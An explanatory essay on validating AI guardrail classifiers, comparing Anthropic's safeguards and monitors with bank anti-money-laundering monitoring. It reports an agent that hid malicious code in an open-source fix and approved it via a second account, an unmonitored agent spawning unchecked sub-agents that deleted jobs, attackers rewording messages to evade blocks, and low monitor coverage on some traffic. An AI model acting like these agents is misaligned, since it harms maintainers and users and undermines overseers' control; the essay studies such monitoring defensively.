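For outcomes analysis, a developer has to write down its predictions before it changes a guardrail, then compare them with the results. It might expect 5,000 wrongful blocks a day and 90% recall, then find 9,000 and 85%. Developers seldom publish enough for outsiders to make this comparison. In its August announcement, Anthropic reported how far biology fallbacks had dropped, but gave no figure for recall before or after the change.

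Anthropic has disclosed more about the two-stage monitors that check its own AI agents for deception and sabotage. The second stage cuts false positives by a factor of about 185, but it also discarded most of the true positives in two of Anthropic's tests, thezvi reports. The company's researchers then read about 50 cases a week. If nearly all of those are false alarms, removing the second stage would leave them with more than 9,000 a week to read. A validator can use these figures because they cover both false alarms and missed cases. They might justify hiring more reviewers or setting the second stage to discard less.

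### Who challenges the builders?

Outside testers already do part of this job. Anthropic says the UK's AI Security Institute, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and the non-profit METR have evaluated its models. According to Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI*, the two government institutes have had access to the company's systems for repeated testing, and their staff know about cyberattacks and intelligence work as well as machine learning.

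thezvi concludes from Anthropic's August figures that the British institute is much better at finding new jailbreaks than the company's other channels, which include a programme that pays outsiders for jailbreaks. Anthropic aims to make its internal testers better than all the participants in that programme combined, a goal that is at least measurable.

METR tested the monitors on Anthropic's own agents. A staff member spent three weeks in February and March looking for ways around them and found several new weaknesses, some of which Anthropic has since fixed. All were less severe than the known weaknesses Anthropic had already been operating with.

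These testers are competent, and their incentives are better than those of the people who built the system. Their influence is more doubtful. The British institute's jailbreak didn't stop Fable 5 from launching in June. In Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), Claude, the company's own model, reviews one of the company's risk assessments. According to thezvi, the review raises a real weakness, but a bank examiner would not consider it independent. The trust that helps govern Anthropic can request an outside review of the report but had not done so.

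Testing an AI model can also cause harm. To measure what a guardrail adds, testers need to know what the model does without it. In July the British institute removed the usual safeguards from Mythos 5 and gave it internet access. The institute ran one challenge 122 times with several models, and ten runs led to actions against real targets online, ai.rud.is reports. In the most serious case, an agent tried to hide malicious code inside a genuine bug fix for an open-source project, then used a second account to approve the change. Validators may therefore need a sealed environment to test a guardrail, whereas a bank's validator can rerun last year's payments without harming anyone.

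### The traffic that never reached the classifier

A guardrail can pass all these checks and still fail because some requests never reach it. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's biology classifiers didn't run on its human feedback platforms, where contractors talk to its models and rate their answers. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) reports that about 50,000 people had access to these platforms and that most could hold open-ended conversations. Outside companies had vetted these contractors, but Anthropic admits that many of those companies could not have screened out even the less capable attackers it worries about.

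The cause was a software flag on the contractors' traffic. Anthropic meant the flag for internal use, and it switched off both the blocking and the record of what the classifiers would have caught, so reviewers had nothing to look at.

Anthropic has said that it manually vets the users it exempts from its classifiers, checking that their organisations are legitimate, follow its policies and protect information properly. That vetting doesn't help when a setting exempts 50,000 people by accident. The 2011 guidance discussed verifying a model's code and studying overrides, either of which might have exposed the problem.

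After discovering the gap, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 check everything people had written on the platforms during those months. It flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from exercises in which contractors deliberately attacked the model. Anthropic found no evidence of worrying misuse in the remaining 62.

This is fairly reassuring, although Sonnet 5 could have missed a contractor who disguised the questions well. Anthropic could do the review only because it had kept the conversations. It also raised its February estimate of the risk from known kinds of chemical and biological weapons from "very low" to "low". The company's main worry is that it may have made similar mistakes elsewhere, and thezvi thinks that is the right worry.

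An alarm that went off whenever a source of traffic stopped producing flags could have caught the fault within days. The contractors had about 400,000 exchanges a day. Anthropic's newest classifiers flagged about 0.05% of ordinary queries in late 2025, which would have meant 200 flags a day from the contractors, but Anthropic recorded none. Even if contractors triggered flags only a hundredth as often, a working system would go a week without one only about once in a million weeks.

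Developers can also send a harmful test request through every route each day and confirm that the classifier blocks it. This works even on routes with too little traffic for a count to be useful.

Coverage matters as much as accuracy because the two multiply:

share of harmful requests caught = share that reaches the classifier × recall on those requests

Suppose a classifier has 95% recall on the traffic it checks, but 1% of all traffic bypasses it. If harmful requests bypass it at the same rate, it catches 94% of them. If half of them bypass it, it catches 47.5%, and raising its recall to 99% would increase that to only 49.5%. Attackers have a strong incentive to look for an unguarded route. In a footnote, Anthropic says an attacker could probably have got a job with one of its contractors, for instance as a tester paid to attack the model.

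Partial coverage causes a milder version of the same problem. Anthropic's monitors read a quarter of the risky-looking actions by its most common coding agents, but only 0.2% of other internal traffic in which a model uses tools. According to ai.rud.is, all the cyber incidents that led Anthropic to raise its estimate of the risk from misaligned models happened in that other traffic. At 0.2% coverage, a monitor has a 1 in 500 chance of reading a one-exchange incident, and only an 18% chance of reading at least one exchange of an incident that lasts for 100.

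In another case, Anthropic found an unmonitored agent only because of the damage it caused. An employee whose AI use the company wasn't logging gave an agent an open-ended task on a sensitive computer cluster. That agent started other agents, which ran without permission checks, and one of them deleted many jobs. Anthropic believes it was trying to delete only its own jobs, but the company has no record to confirm this.

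### A validation record for an invented guardrail

The record below describes an invented classifier on a chatbot with 10 million conversations a day. Its most urgent finding is that one route, which carries only 0.2% of the traffic, has no guardrail. This barely changes the classifier's overall recall if attackers don't know about the route, but an attacker who finds it can send every request through it unchecked.

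**Validation record: attack-code classifier, version 3**

The classifier sends requests for working attack code to a less capable model, at a threshold of 0.40. Its validation is dated 30 days after launch. The validators are two employees from outside the classifier team, who can stop a release, and one outside testing firm.

| Check | Prediction at launch | Finding | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Harm is visible within one conversation | Testers obtained an exploit by splitting the job between three accounts | Search logs weekly for linked accounts |
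| Coverage | Every conversation gets a score | 9,980,000 of 10,000,000 a day; the missing 20,000 all come from one partner's app | Suspend the app until the partner fixes it |
| Daily test requests | Classifier blocks them on all 14 routes | It blocks them on 13; the partner's app is the exception | Repeat after the fix |
| Recall, plain requests | At least 90% | 930 of 1,000, or 93% (95% confidence interval 91–94%) | None |
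| Recall, disguised requests | At least 85% | 148 of 200, or 74% (67–80%) | Retrain within 30 days |
| Misses scoring 0.30 to 0.40 | Fewer than 100 a day | 2 in a sample of 3,000 from 60,000 a day, or about 40 a day (5–145) | Read 10,000 more |
| Total blocks | 6,000 a day | 9,000 a day | Find the cause |
| Harmless requests blocked | 5,000 a day | In a sample of 400 blocks, 300 harmless, 60 dual-use and 40 harmful; about 6,750 harmless a day | Add the 300 to the training data |
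| Conversations nobody can review | 5% of traffic | 8%, from customers who don't allow storage | Ask those customers to review their own logs |

The decision is to keep the threshold at 0.40 and not raise it to reduce false alarms until the classifier catches at least 85% of disguised requests in a new test.

The next validation is due in 90 days, or immediately if the main model changes, a route that normally produces flags stops producing them, or someone reports a jailbreak that works for several kinds of attack.

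## Can a better detector replace a better threshold?

A better detector can cut false alarms without missing more harmful cases, which a developer can't do by moving a threshold. But someone still has to choose a threshold for the better detector, and developers' published figures often don't show whether they changed the detector or the threshold.

Suppose a developer replaces an old classifier with a new one and runs both on the same eight requests. All the scores are invented.

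| Request | Harmful? | Old score | New score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write ransomware | Yes | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Break into a neighbour's router | Yes | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| Copy someone's saved passwords, described as a "backup tool" | Yes | 0.40 | 0.65 |
| Explain how a famous computer virus spread | No | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| Kill a frozen program | No | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| Get back into an account after forgetting the password | No | 0.50 | 0.60 |
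| Fix a bug in a login page | No | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Set up a printer | No | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The results depend on both the classifier and the threshold.

| Threshold | Old: harmful caught | Old: false alarms | New: harmful caught | New: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| 0.55 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| 0.75 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |

Raising the old classifier's threshold from 0.55 to 0.75 cuts false alarms from two to one but lets through the request to break into the router. This change moves the classifier along its *trade-off curve*, which shows its recall at each false-positive rate. The new classifier has a better curve. At a threshold of 0.55, it also gives one false alarm, but it catches all three harmful requests. If a developer reports only that it halved its false alarms, readers can't tell whether it raised the threshold or improved the classifier.

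The new classifier still requires choosing a threshold. A threshold of 0.75 stops no harmless user but misses the password thief. Lowering it to 0.55 catches the thief but also stops someone who has forgotten a password. Which is better depends on how bad each mistake is, as it did with the old classifier.

Some detectors give operators little room to trade false alarms against missed violations. A classifier that outputs the word "safe" or "unsafe" has no threshold to adjust. According to *Iris Content Guard* (2026), which describes a new safety classifier, operators can calculate a score from the probabilities behind the verdict, but these scores tend to bunch near 0 and 1. An operator who raises the threshold enough to get few false alarms then misses many real violations.

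### Machine learning at a Norwegian bank

*Detecting money laundering transactions with machine learning* (Jullum, Løland and colleagues, 2020) is one of the few published tests of machine learning on a large set of real bank alerts. It uses data from DNB, Norway's largest bank. Two of the five researchers worked for DNB, so the test isn't fully independent, but the paper describes its method in enough detail for readers to check the reasoning.

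The researchers used XGBoost, a program that builds many small decision trees, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. They trained it on 13,782 transactions from April 2014 to June 2016. Some were ordinary payments picked at random, some had raised alerts that DNB's staff closed, and some had ended in a report to the authorities. Each transaction came with about 1,100 pieces of information, such as the customer's industry, two months of account history and how often earlier alerts on the same customer had led to a report. From these, the program estimated the probability that the bank should report the transaction.

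Jullum and colleagues tested the model on 4,967 transactions from the second half of 2016. DNB's staff had reviewed 2,557 of these and reported 147. If the staff had worked down the model's ranking instead, they would have found 140 of the 147 after about 1,565 reviews, or 118 after about 1,010. Jullum and colleagues put the reduction in reviews at 36% and 51%. These figures are lower than a direct comparison with the 2,557 reviews gives, because they assume that a bank willing to miss 5% of its reports could also have skipped 5% of its old reviews.

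The model gives a better curve because it finds nearly as many reports with far less work. Cutting reviews from 1,565 to 1,010 is a move along that curve, and it avoids about 25 reviews for every report lost.

The bank's saving could be smaller in real use, because ordinary payments made up only about half of the test transactions but vastly outnumber alerts at a bank. If the model wrongly flagged 0.1% of ordinary payments, that would add two or three reviews to the test but 1,000 for every million ordinary payments in practice. The researchers, however, expect slightly better results in production, because most ordinary payments are easy to recognise. A cautious bank could use the model only to rank the alerts its rules already raise, but that is a harder task. Given one reported and one unreported transaction, the model ranked the reported one higher about 91% of the time across the whole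 test, but only 82% when both had raised alerts.

When the researchers left closed alerts out of the training data, the model got worse. Staff would have had to review 37% of the test transactions instead of 32% to find 95% of the reports. Closed alerts look a lot like reported ones, so training on them helps a model tell the two apart. A guardrail developer who throws away false alarms, or whose only harmless examples are obvious ones such as chats about recipes, loses this benefit.

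*Beyond Defensive Reporting* (2026) finds that machine learning can also pick out most laundering cases in insurance, even though they are extremely rare. The strongest models learned from related kinds of fraud as well as laundering, perhaps because laundering alone gave them too few examples.

### Learning from old suspicions

DNB's model predicts whether the bank would report a customer, not whether the customer is laundering money, because a bank rarely finds out who is guilty. Jullum and colleagues consider this the right target, since the bank's legal task is to report suspicion and a court decides guilt. Their argument is reasonable for a bank that wants to meet its legal duty with fewer staff, but the target is a problem for anyone who wants to catch more launderers.

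A model trained on past reports learns the habits of the people who wrote them. If DNB's analysts were too suspicious of one trade and too trusting of another, the model would reproduce both errors, and the test would score them as correct.

Customers nobody checked are a bigger problem. Suppose a city has 1,000 nail salons and 1,000 car washes, and 20 in each group launder money. The bank's rules happen to flag more salons, so its analysts review 500 salons and 50 car washes. If they recognise every launderer they review, they report about ten salons and one car wash. A model that treats every other business as innocent will learn that salons are ten times as risky as car washes, although the true risk is the same. Next year it will send the analysts even more salons, and their reports will seem to confirm this.

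The DNB test had the same limitation. Nobody had investigated the ordinary payments, but the researchers had to count them all as legitimate. All 147 reports came from alerts, so the bank's old rules had already caught every reported case. If the model had flagged a launderer whom the rules had missed, the researchers would have counted it as a false alarm.

Police could correct these labels, but they follow up few reports and seldom tell banks what they found. The Netherlands comes closer to having an independent label, because banks report "unusual" transactions and a government agency decides which of them are "suspicious". FEC's *OT/VT-narratief* (2024), a paper from a partnership of Dutch financial authorities, explains that legislators kept the two words separate because "suspicious" is a police judgement, and a bank that used it would be calling its customer a criminal in advance.

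A bank could train a model on the agency's decisions instead of its own. But many of those decisions concern people investigators already had on file, so the model would partly learn who the police already knew. And a report the agency never declared suspicious might never have been read. Dutch banks and public bodies are now trying to improve this feedback in a project called NextGen, according to a paper published by the Eerste Kamer, the Dutch Senate.

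### What did Anthropic improve?

Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked because its classifier wasn't yet good enough to separate out the dangerous ones. Anthropic says waiting for a better classifier would have delayed the model by weeks or months. The company set a low threshold instead, so everybody else could use the model sooner, but people with biology questions couldn't get most of them answered.

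The August update cut biology fallbacks by about 85% in the company's tests. It moved the boundary to let through more requests that are very probably harmless, and it made the classifier better at telling harmless questions from dual-use ones. Without a miss rate from before and after the update, readers can't tell how much each change contributed to the drop.

The 85% figure has also changed meaning. In August it referred to biology-related fallbacks. A few weeks later, when it announced Fable 5.1, Anthropic said the safeguards fired 85% less often on *benign* requests about elementary biology and medicine.

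Suppose, for illustration, that the launch classifier caused 1,000 biology fallbacks a day: 700 for elementary questions, 250 for professional research and 50 for harmful requests. If the total fell by 85%, only 150 fallbacks would remain, so at least half of the 300 research and harmful requests would get through. If only the elementary fallbacks fell by 85%, 105 of them would remain along with the other 300, and the total would fall by about 60%. Both of Anthropic's statements can be true without extra misses if elementary questions made up nearly all of the fallbacks at launch. That is plausible, since far more people ask about their blood tests than about virology, but a published miss rate would show whether misses had increased.

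Fable 5.1 came out on September 1, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). Part of its 60% drop in cybersecurity interventions came from the decision to allow vulnerability searches, which changed what the classifier is supposed to block. Suppose 40 of every 100 earlier interventions were for searches that are now allowed. The new policy would remove those 40 without any better detection, so the classifier would have to avoid only 20 of the other 60 to reach a 60% drop. ITPro's *Anthropic says Claude Fable 5.1 ‘sets a new standard for coding’* reports both the figure and the explanation, but a reader who remembers only the figure will attribute the whole drop to a better classifier.

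The size of the reduction also depends on the starting point. Anthropic compares Fable 5.1 with the "previous safeguards on Fable 5", which could mean the safeguards at launch or those in place after July, when Anthropic added a classifier that flagged more harmless coding requests. If, for example, interventions rose from 100 to 150 in July and then fell by 60% to 60, they would be only 40% below the level at launch.

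Allowing vulnerability searches may well be the right policy. In July Anthropic argued that defenders gain more from learning about flaws than attackers do, and programmers can't fix a flaw they don't know about. But it still wanted then to stop Fable from finding flaws that no other widely available model could find. If an attacker had used Fable 5 to find such a flaw in July, the classifier would have missed a harmful request. Finding the same flaw in source code with Fable 5.1 is allowed, so it doesn't count as a miss. The new definition removes some misses from the count along with some false alarms.

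Similarly, if Congress raised the $10,000 threshold for cash reports, banks would file fewer reports the next day without getting any better at recognising launderers.

The classifier itself probably improved too. Anthropic says it chose a wider safety margin for Fable 5.1 because the model is better at cyberattacks. A wider margin would normally produce more false positives, but Anthropic reports fewer than at Fable 5's launch, counting only blocks it didn't intend. To show how much the classifier improved, Anthropic could run the old and new versions on the same requests, judge both by the September rules and publish the two miss rates.

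### A model that reports on its own conversations

Self-assessment, in which Claude judges each conversation it has just had, is a clearer example of a better curve. On Fable 5, Zhang and colleagues measured its recall at 78% against a stronger classifier, with a false-positive rate of 1%.

A Chinese account of the work, 凤凰网's *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户* (2026), reports that the check adds less than 2% to the computation, whereas a separate safety model that rereads the whole conversation can take almost a quarter of a system's computing power. The researchers also compared four models of different sizes at a false-positive rate of 1%, and recall rose from about 16% for the smallest to 96% for the largest. Lowering the smallest model's threshold enough to reach 96% recall would push its false-positive rate above 1%.

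It is less certain whether the bigger models recognise more harm or are better at copying their teacher, Claude Mythos Preview. They learned from example assessments it had written, and a second stage of training rewarded them for setting priorities close to its own. The stronger classifier used as the reference is also a language model following written instructions. The same uncertainty applies to DNB's model, which learned from human analysts instead.

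When the researchers removed every example of either cyberattacks or financial fraud from the training data, recall on the missing subject hardly fell, and for fraud it stayed above 80%. This counts against mere copying, because the models were applying a general understanding of harm to subjects they hadn't been trained on. The experiment doesn't show whether the reference answers used to score them were right.

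Other developers have a similar difficulty. *Iris Content Guard* describes a classifier that learned from labels set by a jury and from a larger teacher model. It was the strongest specialised classifier on public tests, but only after its developers had filtered each test for agreement with their own policy. The filter is reasonable, because a classifier shouldn't be penalised for following a different policy from the test's, but it also removes cases in which the developers' policy itself might be wrong.

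Self-assessment also shows that a good detector can suit one action and not another. According to 凤凰网, when the researchers used it to block attacks as they happened, it only cut the attackers' success rate from 79% to 54%. Attackers could see which message had triggered a block and keep rewording it. Anthropic therefore uses it after the conversation, when the user can't tell that anything was flagged. Every night the system groups the flags by organisation, and accounts with several high-risk flags in a day go to the safety team.

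Grouping flags by customer makes up for some of the errors on individual conversations, as long as reviewers don't rank customers by flag count alone. At 78% recall, a criminal group with 50 harmful conversations would collect about 39 flags. At a 1% false-positive rate, an honest company with 20,000 harmless conversations would collect about 200, so reviewers who started with the most flags would open the honest company first. This is why the priority scores matter, as does the share of a customer's conversations that are flagged. Someone who asks a single dangerous question gets little attention under any of these measures.

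The best evidence that self-assessment works is the cases it led to. Anthropic traced more than 100,000 serious child-abuse violations to a single business customer and sent evidence to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children. In September, Anthropic stopped a group that was using Claude to automate "pig-butchering" scams, in which fraudsters win a victim's trust before taking their money. These cases show that self-assessment can find real, large-scale abuse, but not how much it still misses.

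### Where could independent feedback come from?

Incidents that someone else discovers are the most useful feedback, because their discovery didn't depend on the classifier. Suppose that over a year police and victims trace 20 cyberattacks to people who used a developer's model. The developer checks its records and finds that its classifier had flagged the conversations behind 14 of the attacks. That suggests a recall of 70%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 46% to 88%. The estimate is rough, but it doesn't rely on another classifier's output, and the developer can use the six missed attacks to decide what to train on next.

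Banks can do the same whenever police arrest a launderer, by checking whether their system had ever raised an alert on that customer. Both samples are skewed towards crimes that somebody noticed. An attack that nobody traced to the model can't appear in the developer's sample, and everyone hopes there will never be a biological weapons case to include. Even when a case is known, a developer that deletes its logs after 30 days will often have nothing left to look up.

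Appeals can correct wrongful blocks, such as one that stops Tom from protecting his hospital, but not misses, because an attacker who gets a working exploit won't report it. Retraining a classifier on appeals alone would therefore make it more lenient each round. Appeals also overrepresent people with the time and confidence to argue, and some come from attackers who lie about their purpose. A developer should have someone check a sample of appeals before using them as labels, and pair them with evidence of misses.

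Outside experts can supply knowledge that a developer lacks. Anthropic worked with the US National Nuclear Security Administration to build a classifier that detects conversations about nuclear weapons development. According to Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025), the agency spent a year testing and produced a list of signs that a conversation was heading towards weapons development. Anthropic used the list to train and test the classifier. Anthropic published both error rates, which it didn't do for the biology update. The classifier caught 94.8% of weapons queries and flagged no harmless ones.

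Anthropic ran the test on synthetic conversations, so it is weak evidence of how the classifier would do in real use. Anthropic also says that 96.2% of the classifier's labels were right. If the only errors were the missed weapons queries, about three-quarters of the test conversations must have been about weapons. Almost no ordinary traffic is, so most flags could still be false in real use. A test based on the agency's list also can't reveal a danger that the agency left off it, though experts in nuclear weapons are less likely than another language model to miss the same things as a classifier.

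### The Dutch banks' joint monitor

Companies could also share information, because an AI developer, like a bank, may see only its own part of a scheme. Suppose Marta had made one deposit of about $9,400 at each of three banks within the same two weeks. Each bank would have seen one deposit, but a monitor with access to all three banks would have seen three in 15 days.

Five Dutch banks (ABN AMRO, ING, Rabobank, Triodos Bank and de Volksbank) tried to build such a monitor. They set up Transactie Monitoring Nederland (TMNL) in July 2020, according to the company's own account, *Transaction Monitoring Netherlands* (Siegers, 2024). ACAMS, a professional body for financial crime specialists, reports that the Dutch central bank, two ministries and the agency that receives banks' reports backed it. The government also drafted a bill to give it a firmer legal basis and lift a ban on outsourcing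 transaction monitoring.

The bill would have let the banks pool every customer's transactions, except private individuals' payments under €100. The EU's new anti-money-laundering regulation allows pooling only for higher-risk customers and some others about whom a firm needs more information, according to the Dutch government's *Verschillen en overeenkomsten bepaling over gezamenlijke transactiemonitoring uit het AML-pakket* (Officiële Bekendmakingen). An article on the legal site Mondaq describes the surprise in February 2024 when a Dutch newspaper revealed that TMNL's design conflicted with the regulation. *Shock as Dutch banks’ AML coalition, TMNL winds down operations* (O'Donoghue, 2024) reports that the banks decided that July to wind TMNL down and look for a model the new law would permit.

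The banks ended TMNL because of a legal conflict over whose data they could share, so its end doesn't show that pooled monitoring fails to catch launderers. The EU limit protects millions of customers who have done nothing to attract attention, but it removes much of the benefit of pooling. Marta's single deposit at each of the three banks looks ordinary. If none of them considers her a higher risk, her payments never enter the pool, and the joint monitor can't detect a pattern that shows up only in the banks' combined data.

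The EU rules are also broader than the Dutch bill because they let firms from different industries and countries work together. A bank could share information with a notary or an estate agent, for example. The consultancy Projective Group expects the new rules to allow more data sharing (*EU-Anti-Money Laundering Framework Alert*, 2025).

AI developers would face the same conflict over privacy, with more sensitive data. An attacker can ask one company's model to find a flaw, another's to write part of the exploit and a third's to hide it, so that each company's classifier receives a request that looks fairly innocent. A joint monitor could link these requests if it read everybody's conversations with all three models, but few users would accept that. If the companies shared only the accounts they had already flagged, they would miss attackers none of them had flagged. They would also spread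 one another's mistakes. If one company banned a user because another had, the second ban would look like independent confirmation that the user was dangerous.

Sharing descriptions of confirmed attacks, with users' identities removed, avoids most of this. Anthropic planned in 2025 to share its approach to nuclear safeguards through the Frontier Model Forum, and developers could share examples of real misuse the same way. If five developers each confirm four serious attacks a year, none has enough to test a classifier, but together they have 20. Each could turn those cases into test requests, run them through its own classifier and search its own logs for the same methods, without seeing any other company's conversations.
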